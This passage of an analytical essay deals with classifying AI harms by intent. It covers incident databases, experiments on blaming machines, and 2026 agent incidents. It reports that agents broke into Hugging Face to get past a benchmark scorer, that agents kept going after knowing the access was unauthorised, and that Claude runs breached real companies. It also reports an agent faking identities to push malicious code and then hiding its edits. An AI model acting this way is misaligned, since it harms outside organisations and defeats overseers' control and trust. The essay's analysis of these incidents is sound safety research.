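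The purpose label alone would treat a fake nude image from an app built to make them the same as a misread invoice, since both uses fit the provider's purpose. Combining it with the codebook's separate field for the type of risk distinguishes the two cases. The codebook's first rule for close calls is to check whether a person deliberately used AI to harm.

| | A person deliberately used AI to harm | Nobody did |
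|---|---|---|
| Within the provider's purpose | an abuser makes a fake nude image with an app built for that | a payment system misreads an invoice |
| Misuse | a fraudster clones a voice with a program sold for audiobooks | a patient takes medical advice from a chatbot sold as entertainment |

The left column brings back Hoffmann's distinction between harm by design and misuse. The bottom right cell is for well-meaning people, whom her category of malicious misuse leaves out.

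Even this arrangement can hide intent. The codebook places a fake political video under malicious use if a campaign or a known political group made it. If a single fake spreads and nobody identifies its maker, it goes under false or misleading information, which the codebook defines as content that misled people without anyone intending to deceive them. Somebody may well have made the fake to deceive people, but it is recorded as unintentional because its maker is unknown.

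A similar problem affects AI agents. The codebook has a category for systems that act against people's intent in pursuit of an objective, but it gives an agent deleting files as an example of a system that lacks capability or reliability. Coders therefore don't have to ask whether the agent deleted the files as a means to something else, and a count of incidents in which systems pursued their own objectives could be too low.

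### Measuring agreement

Coders can agree often just because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agree no more often than chance would produce.

Coders can often agree on intent by chance when most incidents get the same label. Suppose two coders assign labels at random in the proportions of CSET's early figures: 72% accident, 24% unclear, and 4% deliberate or expected. They will agree about 58% of the time (0.72² + 0.24² + 0.04²). If two real coders who used the labels in the same proportions agreed on 80% of incidents, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.53. If the three labels were equally common, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa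 of 0.70.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, one language model coded all the incidents and another independently coded a 10% sample for comparison. The researchers repeated this comparison three times.

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who or what suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm first arose | 0.73–0.80 |
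| Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 |

These are good results, but the study reports no separate figure for the purpose label. The best indirect evidence is agreement on the type of risk, because coders have to separate deliberate harm from failure when they choose one. A kappa near 0.9 would be hard to reach if they often disagreed on that distinction. But the figure covers 24 types of risk, and most pairs of types don't differ in intent, so it can't show how well coders agreed on borderline cases. Agreement about deployers is lower in the worst case, which matters because coders have to say whether a deployer or someone else misused the system.

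Both models also come from Anthropic and could share the same mistakes, so the main model's agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.92 across the labels) is more reassuring than agreement between the two models. But if a newspaper article is wrong about a company's intentions, people and models relying on it can agree completely and still be wrong.

### How much harm is deliberate

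The schemes give very different estimates.

| Collection | What counts as deliberate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's early sample, 100 incidents | somebody responsible expected the behaviour | 4% |
| Hoffmann's sample, 200 incidents | harm by design, misuse or attack | at least 24% |
| Slattery and colleagues, risks from 74 documents | an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| *Whose Risks Count?*, all 9,001 incidents | malicious actors and misuse | 43% |
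| *Whose Risks Count?*, 1,901 incidents matched to company filings | malicious actors and misuse | 8% |

Hoffmann's 24% counts only the 48 incidents that were harm by design or misuse, so the true share in her sample is higher. Some of the growth since CSET's early sample is probably real, because she reports a surge in pornographic fakes as the tools became easier to find online. But the definitions also changed, so the table cannot show how much of the growth is real.

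The last two rows use the same definition and come from the same study. The share falls from 43% to 8% because the smaller set includes only incidents involving companies that file reports with the American securities regulator. Of the 3,828 malicious incidents in the full collection, 1,706 name no company or other organisation that provided or deployed the system. The smaller set therefore leaves out crimes by anonymous fraudsters but keeps crashes and chatbot errors at large companies. Someone could cite a credible figure to argue either that AI harm is mostly accidental or that misuse is the leading problem.

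### Who supplied the trigger

Some collections cover only AI agents. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security company Enkrypt AI, separates attacks and misuse seen in real use from "safety failures", in which no adversary supplied the trigger. Two other groups cover disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. An investigator may be able to find the trigger in a web page or message that the agent read, without learning what the agent's owner wanted. An agent hijacked through a stranger's planted instruction would correctly count as the victim of an attack.

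The question is less useful when the pressure comes from the owner. If a manager gives an agent an impossible deadline and it starts threatening people, no adversary supplied the trigger, so this would presumably be a safety failure whether the manager was careless or hoped for threats. The registry uses a rule-based program to classify each record, and a curator reviews the result. Whenever the curator overrides the program, the registry keeps a written reason, which would help with disputes over such cases because readers can see why the label changed.

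### What news reports leave out

The people who know most about a company's intentions seldom contribute to these records. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their filings. Journalists supply most of the evidence, and they tend to write about events that attract attention, such as a fraud committed with a cloned voice, rather than a scheduling program that slightly worsens thousands of people's weeks. Hoffmann suspects that the databases therefore overrepresent misuse relative to integration harm.

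Evidence about intent can also emerge long after the harm. In Arkansas, neither the agency that used the home-care software nor the company that sold it found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect it. Someone classifying the incident from the first complaints would not have known whether the state had meant to cut people's care or had made a mistake. A database can revise its entries when such evidence appears, but most incidents never lead to a trial or an official inquiry.

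The four invented debt collectors show how much depends on the evidence. A coder who knew everything about them could label them as follows.

| The operator | CSET's early taxonomy | Hoffmann | *Whose Risks Count?*, purpose label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordered the threats | deliberate or expected | AI misuse | misuse by the deployer |
| expected them and did not care | deliberate or expected | borderline | within purpose |
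| failed to check | accident | failure of human oversight | within purpose |
| could not have known | accident | AI failure | within purpose |

A newspaper, however, might report only that forty people received frightening letters and that the business blamed its software. From that report alone, a coder would probably label all four cases as accidents or unclear in the first scheme, as unintentional in the second and as within purpose in the third. The man who ordered the threats would benefit most, because he could get the same labels as the innocent man by keeping quiet.

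Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting that collects detailed information about the systems involved. This would help with her 48 undecided cases, where a coder needs to know which model someone used. It would do less to expose the debt collector unless the form also included a question about what he had seen in the trial run. Even then, he would be filling in the form himself and might not answer truthfully.

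## Experiments on how people assign cause and blame

Jurors and newspaper readers judge AI harms without the codebook that incident database coders use, and psychologists have run controlled experiments to find out how. They usually write a short story, change a detail or two for different groups of participants, and compare the groups' ratings to see which details matter. Participants rate how wrong an act was, or how far somebody caused the harm and deserves blame for it, rather than labeling the harm as misuse or accident.

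### Judging people

Studies of human wrongdoing provide a baseline. In 2008 the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class with a partner. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, he varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether it did. Ratings of how wrong her action was depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on whether her partner was burned. Ratings of blame depended on all three.

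People judging other people consider both intent and outcome. Intent usually counts for more, though *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* cites evidence that outcomes can matter more than usual when the person judging is distracted.

Some of the outcome's effect on blame may be a mistake. In the experiments in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, some participants saw either a lucky or an unlucky version of events, while others saw both. Luck affected blame about half as much among those who saw both, but it affected the punishment chosen in both groups. Jurors see only the version that happened, so they may blame a defendant for bad luck more than they would if they saw both.

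### Judging machines

*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, reports dozens of experiments in which Americans judged the same act by a person or a machine, such as accidentally digging up a grave with an excavator. César Hidalgo summarised the results in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Participants were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when somebody was physically hurt.

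*Trusting machines versus humans* (Hidalgo, 2021) reports that in such cases people also tend to see a machine's act as more harmful than the same act by a person. This complicates the outcome test, because the size of a harm shouldn't depend on who caused it.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, repeated most of a set of these scenarios with 625 people in Britain and got similar but smaller effects. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was. Zhang and her colleagues then fitted formulas that predict wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), with both running from 0 to 1. For a person, the formula is

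W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

They had also told some participants that the machine could plan and act for itself, and others that it could not. These two machines have different formulas:

- able to plan: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- unable to plan: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

Putting extreme values into the formulas gives the following predictions.

| Act | Person | Machine able to plan | Machine unable to plan |
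|---|---|---|---|
| severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.365 | 0.413 | 0.578 |
| failed attempt (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.533 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| severe deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.800 |

People judge the simple machine much more harshly than the person for an accident, as Hidalgo's summary predicts. But the summary is too strong, because people judge even the simple machine's act as worse when it seems intentional. They judge a machine much more like a person once they think it can plan. Telling participants that the machine could feel had no consistent effect.

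These formulas describe a correlation. Participants decided for themselves how intentional each act was, and someone who already thought an act wrong may have called it intentional for that reason. Half of the intention ratings were 0.2 or lower, so the last two rows of the table are based on fewer answers.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) avoided the first problem by telling participants what the machine knew. Its 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The outcome also varied: either the season was dry and many local people became ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

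Knowledge mattered far more than anything else, for the robot as well as for the employee and the company. On a standard measure of effect size, the effect on blame was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.002 for the outcome. Participants were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the employee did, even when they could choose more cautious wording such as "had information". These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. One possible explanation is that a robot that makes its own decisions is like Zhang and colleagues' planning machine, which people judged much as they judged a person.

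When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than they blamed it when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. But the drop in the robot's blame when people fell ill was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

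*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, in which people also looked for a responsible human. When an AI system gave a plainly discriminatory reason for a decision, such as someone's race, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more. Unfairness mostly raised blame for developers, and harmfulness mostly raised blame for users.

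How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who thought it didn't chose not to blame the AI, and the others blamed it about as much as they blamed the people. An average can hide such a split. If half of a group rates an AI's blame at 0 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 80, the average is 40 even though nobody chose that rating.

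### The hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to testing how people respond to the difference between misuse and a system's own wrongdoing. Its five studies, with British and American participants, were all based on one story in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

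In Study 1, fifty people read that a user named Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly". He did not mention hacking or any other crime, and the AI decided by itself that robbing bank accounts was the best way to do what he asked. Participants scored Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved, and how far each could have foreseen what happened. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI. Because the scores were separate, a participant could blame both fully or blame neither.

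The AI scored higher than Brown for causality (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). Participants thought the losses would have been much less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3). Of their explanations, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

Study 2 varied whether Brown or the AI chose the goal and the means. In the first version, Brown chose both, telling the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In the second, which was almost the same as Study 1, Brown chose the goal and the AI chose the means. In the third, Brown only told the AI about his political ambitions and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, and it chose both the goal and the means.

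When Brown ordered the hack, the scores reversed, with Brown getting 82 for causality and the AI 62.2. The gap in blame was larger, at 86.7 for Brown and 47.4 for the AI. But letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made almost no difference. Its causality score was 79.5 when it chose only the means and 78.1 when it chose both.

Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159 people for Study 2, but their groups of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162, and they don't explain the difference. Their main analysis also implies 162, while one of the tests on the first group implies that it had 55 members. The error hardly affects the reversal, because even three extra people in a group of 54 could move its average by less than six points, and the smallest of these reversed gaps is about 20.

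The table gives the scores from the first four studies, rounded to whole numbers, with causality first and blame second.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: AI chooses to hack | 42, 45 | 80, 78 | |
| Study 2: Brown orders the hack | 82, 87 | 62, 47 | |
| Study 2: AI chooses to hack | 51, 50 | 80, 74 | |
| Study 2: AI also chooses the goal | 48, 49 | 78, 73 | |
| Study 3: AI orders Brown to hack | 84, 87 | 56, 57 | |
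| Study 3: AI asks for money, Brown chooses to hack | 93, 94 | 27, 26 | |
| Study 4: Brown orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 86, 88 | 54, 49 | 78, 78 |
| Study 4: AI chooses to hack, developer tested too little | 38, 36 | 73, 68 | 82, 82 |

The bank's losses were the same in every story, so all of the stories would fall into one category under the outcome test. But participants in Study 2 blamed the AI more when it chose the crime itself, and its blame score rose from 47 to 74. This is more evidence that people don't judge machines only by outcomes.

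Part of the reversal may come from the wording, however. Carro and Lagnado called Brown "a malicious user" in the version where he ordered the hack but left out "malicious" in the other two, so participants were responding to a judgment of his character as well as to what he did.

In the third version, Brown asked the AI for nothing, yet participants gave him 49 for blame, almost the same as when he asked it for money. Some participants may have taken his talk about campaign funds as a hint, and others may have chosen a number near the middle because they weren't sure. Either way, the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

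### Intending an action and intending an outcome

Carro and Lagnado explain Study 2 by separating two kinds of intention. An agent intends an action if it acts knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint. It intends an outcome if it brings about a result it wanted or predicted. For example, an engineer who opens a dam's gates to relieve the pressure, and drowns campers they didn't know were downstream, intends the action but not the deaths. Intending an outcome includes oblique intent, because predicting the result is enough.

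In all three versions of the bank story, participants gave the higher causality score to the agent that intended the action. In one version, the AI carried out the hack only because Brown ordered it. In the other two, the AI freely chose the hack.

Whoever freely chose to rob the accounts presumably also knew that somebody would lose money, so the stories can't show which kind of intention mattered. Testing that requires an agent who acts freely without foreseeing the harm, which Stuart and Kneer included in their experiment. Their agent, Jarvis, always chose to use the fertiliser, but people blamed him much more if he knew what it would do to the water. So people do care about the intended outcome, at least if predicted outcomes count as intended, and intending the action can't be the whole explanation.

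Participants also hardly distinguished an AI pursuing its user's goal from one pursuing its own. The system-goal test doesn't distinguish them either, since the hack was a means to getting money in both cases. The difference would matter to an engineer, because a clearer instruction from Brown might have prevented the hack in the first case, whereas in the second he had given no instruction to improve. How much people blame a system is therefore a poor guide to what would make it safe.

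### Trading places

Study 3 reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people for it. (The averages in their text differ slightly from those in their tables, which are the ones used here.)

When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, Brown got the higher causality score in either role. When he gave the order, he scored 82 and the AI scored 62. When the AI gave the order, he scored 84 and the AI scored 56, even though participants read that it was a "rogue" system that wanted money for its own political campaign.

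The pattern is different when both agents are human. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* varied the intent of both agents, and participants generally rated the later agent higher on cause, blame and deserved punishment. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order, but that an AI has little choice about obeying one.

When the instruction was only to make money, whoever decided to hack the bank got the higher score. But Brown's blame score was 94 when he made that decision, while the AI's was 74 when it did. The robot in Stuart and Kneer's experiment also got less blame than a person who made the same decision as the robot.

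Other recent experiments are less consistent. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) described an assistant who deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In their first study (720 participants), people judged a chatbot assistant more harshly than a human one. In the second (684 participants), the assistant was named Ezal and called simply an AI or a human, and people judged the AI less harshly. If changes this small can reverse the result, there is probably no general rule about whether people judge machines more harshly than humans.

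Manoli and colleagues did find that participants were harsher on AI in one respect. After reading about Ezal the AI, participants thought worse of AI systems in general, but reading about Ezal the human didn't make them think worse of humans.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

Study 4 added the company that had built the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer's tests had already shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks. The developer released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. In the other version, the AI chose to hack the bank, and the developer had not tested it enough to notice the danger. After the final exclusions, 159 participants remained.

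The first developer was reckless and the second looks negligent. The law treats recklessness as worse, but participants' blame ratings did not differ significantly (78 for the reckless developer and 82 for the negligent one). They did think the reckless developer could have foreseen more (81 against 62). The comparison is imperfect, because the reckless developer shared the story with a malicious user who could take some of the blame. Still, participants put a lot of blame on both developers for a hack neither wanted, which counts against Hidalgo's claim, in City Journal's *man judging machine*, that people either think a human did something intentionally or excuse him completely.

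Adding the developer also made Brown seem less necessary to the losses. When he ordered the hack in Study 2, participants put the likelihood of the losses without him at 24. In Study 4 they put it at 59 but blamed him just as much. Like Dennis Thompson, they seem to have rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done it.

When the AI chose the hack, Brown's blame score fell from 50 in Study 2 to 36 in Study 4. The AI's fell from 74 to 68, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the chain affects only how people judge the other humans. But their analysis found no significant difference between the two falls, so the data don't establish this. Besides adding the developer, the new story also had Brown go shopping while the AI worked.

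Study 5, with about 160 participants, divided the AI into a language model that planned the steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated his causality at 88.7, the language model's at 51.8 and the tool's at 56.7. When the AI chose the hack, they rated Brown's at 25, the model's at 68.7 and the tool's at 78.4. In that version they also blamed the tool more than the model (79.3 against 69.9), even though the model had directed it to hack the accounts. When judging the two pieces of software, participants gave more weight to carrying out the crime than to planning it.

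Carro and Lagnado report that dividing the AI into two parts lowered its causality score from 79.5 to 68.7. However, 68.7 is the language model's score alone. The two parts average about 73.5, so the fall was roughly half as large as they report. Brown's fall from 51 to 25 doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that describing the machinery in more detail can make the user look less important, which a defence lawyer could use.

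### From short stories to courtrooms

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results matter to the law because legal judgments about causation often rely on common sense. Participants blamed the developer heavily even when the AI had chosen the crime, which suggests that a company may not escape blame by pointing to its system's independence. However, participants in these experiments usually read a few paragraphs online and answer alone, while jurors hear both sides, receive legal instructions and discuss the case with each other.

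The results can help predict how jurors and the public will react, but they can't show which classification is right. If most people think a robot knew about the polluted water, that doesn't make it true. Stuart and Kneer accept this but add that if enough people blame machines, the practice will eventually gain moral and legal significance.

A machine's description also affects how people judge its mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could change the description to influence those judgments. In their study, a severe accident scored 0.578 for a machine that could not plan and 0.413 for one that could. A developer facing a lawsuit over an accident might therefore do better to call its product an agent than a tool. A classification that changed with the product's description would be no use for choosing a remedy.

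Carro and Lagnado also used only one story about one unnamed AI. Their results might be different for a self-driving car, or for a harm less obviously criminal than robbing a bank. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) had participants rate 14 kinds of AI, and how much they saw an AI as a moral agent depended on the kind.

The most serious limit is that the stories state as fact what would be in dispute in a real case. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that "investigations confirmed" what had happened, that Brown never asked for a crime, and that the AI made its decision "autonomously". The experiments therefore test only how people judge a case once they know what anyone intended. They skip the hardest part of the human-intent test, which is working out those intentions.

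A more realistic experiment could use the invented debt collector. Participants would see the forty letters, a few pages of the agent's logs and a statement from the owner blaming his software, and would have to decide what he knew. Some might assume the worst about him, and others might believe him. Those who couldn't decide might judge the case mostly by what happened to the debtors, because that would be the only part they could be sure of.

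## The agent incidents of 2026 sorted by each test

Participants in the bank experiments read that investigators had confirmed who chose the crime. After a real incident, somebody has to work this out from activity logs, the reasoning agents write as they work, and companies' statements about themselves. In 2026, AI developers and a British government body published enough of this material to apply all three tests to real agents. Most incidents happened while people were testing or training the agents, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

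### The espionage campaign

A clear case of misuse came shortly before the 2026 incidents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. The spies chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The spies split the job into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

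Under the human-intent test, the campaign was clearly intentional harm, because the spies picked the victims and wanted their information, even though software did most of the hands-on work. Under the system-goal test, Claude broke in as a means of completing its tasks, although the spies had misled it about whether the owners consented. Under the outcome test, the campaign was a handful of intrusions in which outsiders took private data.

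### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face the following July looks similar to what came before if it is judged by outcome. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had broken in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The damage was the same on both dates, but the incident had first looked like a crime and now looked more like an industrial accident.

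To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. The agents were told to use only that weakness and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

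Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

The agents held those discussions on a shared server that OpenAI had provided for installing software, where they found they could leave messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

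The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Over the following week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

### What the agents were after

Early accounts gave the agents a simple motive, which was to cheat on a test. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and The Decoder wrote that they had broken in to steal solutions.

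A month later, METR reported that many agents had little use for a stolen solution, because they were already confident that their task didn't have one. They also had the flag or could easily get it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so an agent could produce the right string without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring software to check their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could get past this check.

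METR had the motives classified for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was to understand the scorer or get access to its code for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or the records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. The motives overlapped a good deal, with 97 agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 showing some interest in solutions or records. However, an agent might have sought the records for reasons other than copying an answer.

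The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the string they already had. OpenAI says some kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, without improving their score.

These figures are uncertain because METR's team had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR did not have time to check the motive labels in detail, and it can't rule out that Sol misled it. OpenAI, in an account published on the same day as METR's, still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer.

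The attributed motive changed from stealing answers to understanding the scorer, but the outcome stayed the same, and so did the classification under every test. On either account, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and the break-in was a means to a passing score.

The remedy does depend on the agents' motive. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI could have kept answers out of reach. That would not have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer's code. Telling those agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag would have removed their main reason for the attack, but they would presumably have submitted their reverse-engineered flags, and OpenAI would have recorded passes on tasks that nobody can do. Teaching agents to report a broken task and stop should work whichever motive was stronger, and OpenAI says it is now training them to do this.

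Some agents also seem to have wanted to help other agents or the group. The classification identified this motive in 21 of the 100. Several agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the others learn about the scorer. One agent agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, after others urged it to sacrifice itself. An agent like that might have kept attacking Hugging Face even if OpenAI had guaranteed that it would pass. With 700 attackers, "the system" may not have had a single aim.

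There is less doubt about what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but noted that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, and concluded, "We should continue." In the samples it checked, METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, this is misalignment, not a mistake, because the agents knew their developer did not want this.

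Whether the agents aimed at harm still depends on how one describes the harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The agents were trying to gain unauthorised access, but as far as anyone has found, disrupting Hugging Face's service was not part of their reason for the attack.

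### What OpenAI intended and what it overlooked

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It repeated that the behaviour was unintended when it released its technical report in August (Fortune, 2026).

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed in Scientific American with the argument that the system did what it was told because people had asked it to hack. He put an attack on another firm "on the list of not okay" methods. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. The agents' instructions support his view, because they limited each agent to one weakness in one program.

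A better criticism is that people created the conditions for the attack. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have had no solution, along with very large budgets for working on them. It left out the safeguards that surround its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the tendency to break into infrastructure during these tasks fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The company also monitors the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it wasn't doing so in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. (That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors.)

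OpenAI had also unintentionally reinforced some of the habits behind the attack. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. People designed the training process that made such an attack more likely, though no human directed the attack itself.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared server. OpenAI's security staff blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board the internal team had seen.

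On this account, negligence is easier to argue than recklessness, because OpenAI describes people who each saw only part of the risk. But almost all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR had agreed not to investigate the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and METR's staff admit that some of their judgment calls reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' goals much more closely than what the managers knew.

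Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. These records would give outsiders most of what they need to apply the system-goal test. They would help less in judging negligence, which in this case depends partly on what one team told another in May.

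Even if OpenAI's statement is true, the question of fault remains open. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

### A simulated target that turned out to be real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

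Here people had asked for an attack. Each task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in the instructions that everything was a simulation with no internet access, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment.

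Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently.

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, was attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious piece of software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, one of them belonging to a security company. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
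- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Whether the human-intent test counts these harms as intended depends on how the act is described. Anthropic's staff wanted Claude to break into a computer, but not into anybody's real computer. They were like a film director who tells an actor to fire a gun that both believe is a prop. If the gun injured someone, most people would call it an accident and then ask who was supposed to check the gun.

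Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and says the models were doing what the test asked under a false belief about where they were. This is convincing for most of the runs. If a model has good reason to think its target is simulated, the harm to a real company comes from missing information, as with the chatbot's joke at the funeral.

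Calling these incidents mistakes is less convincing once a model has recognised that a system is real. Anthropic says that models that kept going after that point did so because they assumed the system was part of the challenge. But its description of the four Opus 4.7 runs mentions this assumption in only two, which leaves the other two unexplained. On Shah and colleagues' definitions, those runs began as mistakes and arguably became misalignment partway through. Anthropic has an interest in the milder description, because a misconfigured test is easier to fix than a misaligned model. To its credit, it admits that the line between the two isn't sharp and that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what it wants.

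The outcome test does not depend on what Claude believed or intended. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that starts from the unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. That access is probably what matters most to the companies affected. The two that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions, and knowing that Claude thought they were part of the test would not have made their data any safer.

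### An attack that a maintainer refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

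In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The Institute found no real-world harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

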